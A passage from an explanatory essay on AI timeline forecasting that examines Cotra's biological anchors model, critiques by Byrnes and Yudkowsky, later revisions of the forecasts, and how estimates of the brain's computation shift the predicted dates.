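Cotra also thought that a machine would need much more than one lifetime's computation, and settled "somewhat arbitrarily" on a median of 1,000 times as much. AI systems learn from far more experience than people do. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar played for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also be born with some understanding of faces, language and physical objects. Lastly, she cited a brief comparison by Paul Christiano,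 who found that human inventions often take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to make as their natural counterparts.

Developers have since gone well past 10²⁴ FLOP. Training Google's PaLM language model took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ in 2022. *Model counts*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model with an estimate over 10²⁶. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶, or 500 lifetimes. There have probably been larger runs since, but developers rarely publish the numbers needed to estimate them. The existing estimates are rough. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* gives 1.5 × 10²⁶ but calls the figure speculative, with a likely range from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶.

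### Why 500 lifetimes did not produce an adult

Grok 4 could answer questions on more subjects than any one person, but it could not take over the full range of an adult's work. Perhaps the brain does far more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. For one lifetime to equal Grok 4's training, the brain would have to perform

(5 × 10²⁶) / 10⁹ = 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s,

which is five times the top of Carlsmith's range. So no figure within his range can explain the gap. A much higher one could. If every neuron needed a deep network to imitate it, the brain would perform 10²¹ FLOP/s and a lifetime would come to 10³⁰ FLOP, which no known training run has approached.

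A better-supported explanation is that artificial networks learn less from each experience than people do. GPT-3's 100 lifetimes of reading are direct evidence of this, although part of the excess is explained by the breadth of what it learns. A language model learns medicine, law and dozens of languages, which no person does or needs to do in one lifetime.

Evolution's contribution is harder to measure. The lifetime figure counts only what a brain does from birth. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* suggests that evolution built many specific cost functions, which are signals that determine what different parts of the cortex learn to do better. They take up little space in the genome, but evolution may have needed a vast number of generations to find them. Engineers might rediscover them with little computation or might have to search for a long time. Cotra's evolution figure is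 a very rough guide to how much computation that search could take at worst.

AI researchers may also lack a learning method that the brain uses. This overlaps with the point about inefficiency, since the missing method would be one that learns as much from a year's experience as a child does.

### Byrnes on the missing algorithm

Steven Byrnes explored this possibility in *Brain-inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor* (2021). He assumed that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm very different from today's deep networks, that people can understand it, and that somebody will eventually work it out. Cotra's point about companies then loses its force, because nobody can buy a training run for an algorithm that doesn't exist yet. Byrnes thought it plausible, meaning more than 25 per cent likely, that industrial-scale systems would follow within ten years once the algorithm existed,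 and that training one would cost less than $10 million.

He also objected to Cotra's factor of 1,000. At the efficiency he assumed for chips, running 10¹⁵ FLOP/s takes about 200 kilowatts, while a brain uses 20 watts. The conversion from neurons to FLOP therefore already includes a 10,000-fold penalty for using human technology, and multiplying by another 1,000 because human inventions are inefficient counts that inefficiency twice. This is a good objection to the comparison with natural counterparts, but it doesn't address the evidence on data, because an estimate of the brain's speed doesn't allow for a machine that needs 100 lifetimes of reading. Byrnes has to assume that a brain-like algorithm would learn as quickly as a brain. On that assumption, he guessed that the factor should be well below one, since a program that used the brain's methods directly would need less arithmetic than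 one that imitated neurons.

DeepMind trained AlphaStar in 14 days. At the same computing speed, a machine could get through thirty years of experience, or 10²⁴ FLOP, in 140 days, which is about 80 seconds of experience every second. That depends on spreading the work over many chips. A commenter argued that this should be easy, because AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, learned from many games played at once. Byrnes was less sure how much of the learning could be done in parallel. If ten copies of an artificial eight-year-old spend an hour on ten different activities, it may or may not be possible to merge what they learned into one copy. Some lessons also have to come in order, such as multiplication before advanced algebra.

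Another commenter wrote that the argument depends mostly on its assumptions, and asked why anyone should believe that the algorithm is understandable or that people will find it before they reach general AI some other way. Byrnes answered that he was only working out what would follow if it were understandable. He has since defended part of the premise. According to a summary of *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he thinks that today's language models are not general AI, and that their book knowledge hides large gaps in their ability to carry out long plans on their own. AI companies have meanwhile made much progress without any such algorithm, so his scenario is now about what remains to be achieved.

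### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), written largely as a dialogue with imaginary versions of earlier forecasters, starting with Moravec. He mainly argued that brains and machines use computation differently, so the amount one needs is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that general AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant, and thought Cotra's dates were too late.

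Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism targeted assumptions the model explicitly does not make. In Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended the model as a way to set limits on the date of transformative AI. On this view, if existing methods would produce transformative AI given enough computation, it should arrive roughly by the year that much computation becomes affordable, and a better method would only bring the date forward. This supports the upper end of the forecast more than the median of 2052, which is too late to be a best guess if better methods would probably bring the date forward.

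Judging by actual models, Yudkowsky seems to have been right about the difference between brains and machines. Mistral Large 4 can write useful software at about 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, roughly 1/200 of the central brain estimate, while Grok 4's training used 500 times the lifetime figure. Machines so far seem to need less computation than a brain to do a piece of work and far more to learn how. But no wholly new method has taken over since he wrote. Most of the progress has come from more computation and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra expected.

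### How the forecast has aged

Cotra shortened her timelines within two years, moving her median to 2040 in 2022. Tom Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up AI research to her model in 2023 and got a median of 2043. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research changed several of the model's inputs, and gave a median of 2030 or earlier for general AI in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*.

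Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from February 2026, traces most of the error to a single input. It relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the forecasts of Cotra and Davidson with Epoch AI's data. The two had been roughly right about spending and the price of chips. But they expected better algorithms to make each FLOP about 1.3 times as useful every year, and the actual figure was about 3. Together with smaller errors, this meant that effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with how efficiently algorithms use it, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Over six years the gap compounds to

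(10.7 / 3.6)⁶ ≈ 700.

Cotra had written that algorithmic progress was the part she had studied least. Her main source was a 2020 paper about image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers find it easier to improve at a narrow test. Later work found much faster progress on hard tasks than on ones that AI had nearly mastered.

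Crox's version of the model gives a median of 2030 with Epoch's numbers. Astral Codex Ten takes this as a sign that the method was sound, since the date matches what many forecasters now believe, but those forecasters could also be wrong. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to the retrospective, argues that the hard part was always estimating how much computation general AI requires, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. It adds that Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who praised her model, kept the framework but replaced the biological anchors with his own estimates.

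Other forecasters have also moved away from brain estimates. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a model that estimates the computation required for an automated programmer from time horizons, which measure the tasks an AI can complete by how long they take a human expert. That step uses no estimate of the brain's FLOP/s. Cotra now works at METR, the organisation that measures these horizons. In January 2026 she gave a 10 per cent chance to near-full automation of AI research by the end of the year, according to a summary of her predictions on Planned Obsolescence. In March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, also on Planned Obsolescence, that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

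### How far the cortex question moves the dates

Suppose that the computation available for training grows by a factor g each year. Changing the amount required by a factor k then moves the date by

log k / log g years.

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If only the cortex matters and it does a fifth of the brain's computation, reproducing a lifetime of computation takes a fifth as much compute, which at that growth rate moves the forecast date a year earlier. The shift is about twice as large in the version of Cotra's model that assumes a brain-sized network, because a lower estimate of the brain's computation implies a smaller network, which also needs fewer training examples.

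| Change to the brain figure | Shift if training cost is proportional to it | Shift for a brain-sized network |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex only, 96% of the total (synapses) | under two weeks | under three weeks |
| Cortex only, 50% | 5 months | 10 months |
| Cortex only, 19% (neurons) | 1 year | 2 years |
| 10¹³ or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s instead of 10¹⁵ | 2.9 years either way | 5.7 years either way |

The cortex most likely accounts for half or more of the brain's computing power, so leaving out the rest of the brain probably brings the forecast date forward by less than a year. With the lifetime figure, leaving it out doesn't change any future date, because training runs passed both the whole brain's 10²⁴ FLOP and the cortex's 5 × 10²³ FLOP years ago.

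The shifts would be smaller if the calculation included better algorithms. With effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year, a fivefold saving shifts the date by about eight months and a hundredfold error shifts it by about two years. The shifts would be larger if growth slowed, as it eventually must, because companies cannot multiply their spending indefinitely. If training compute only doubled each year, the fivefold saving would shift the date by 2.3 years and the hundredfold error by 6.6. At any rate of growth, the error on either side of 10¹⁵ moves the date nearly three times as far as the largest saving from the cortex.
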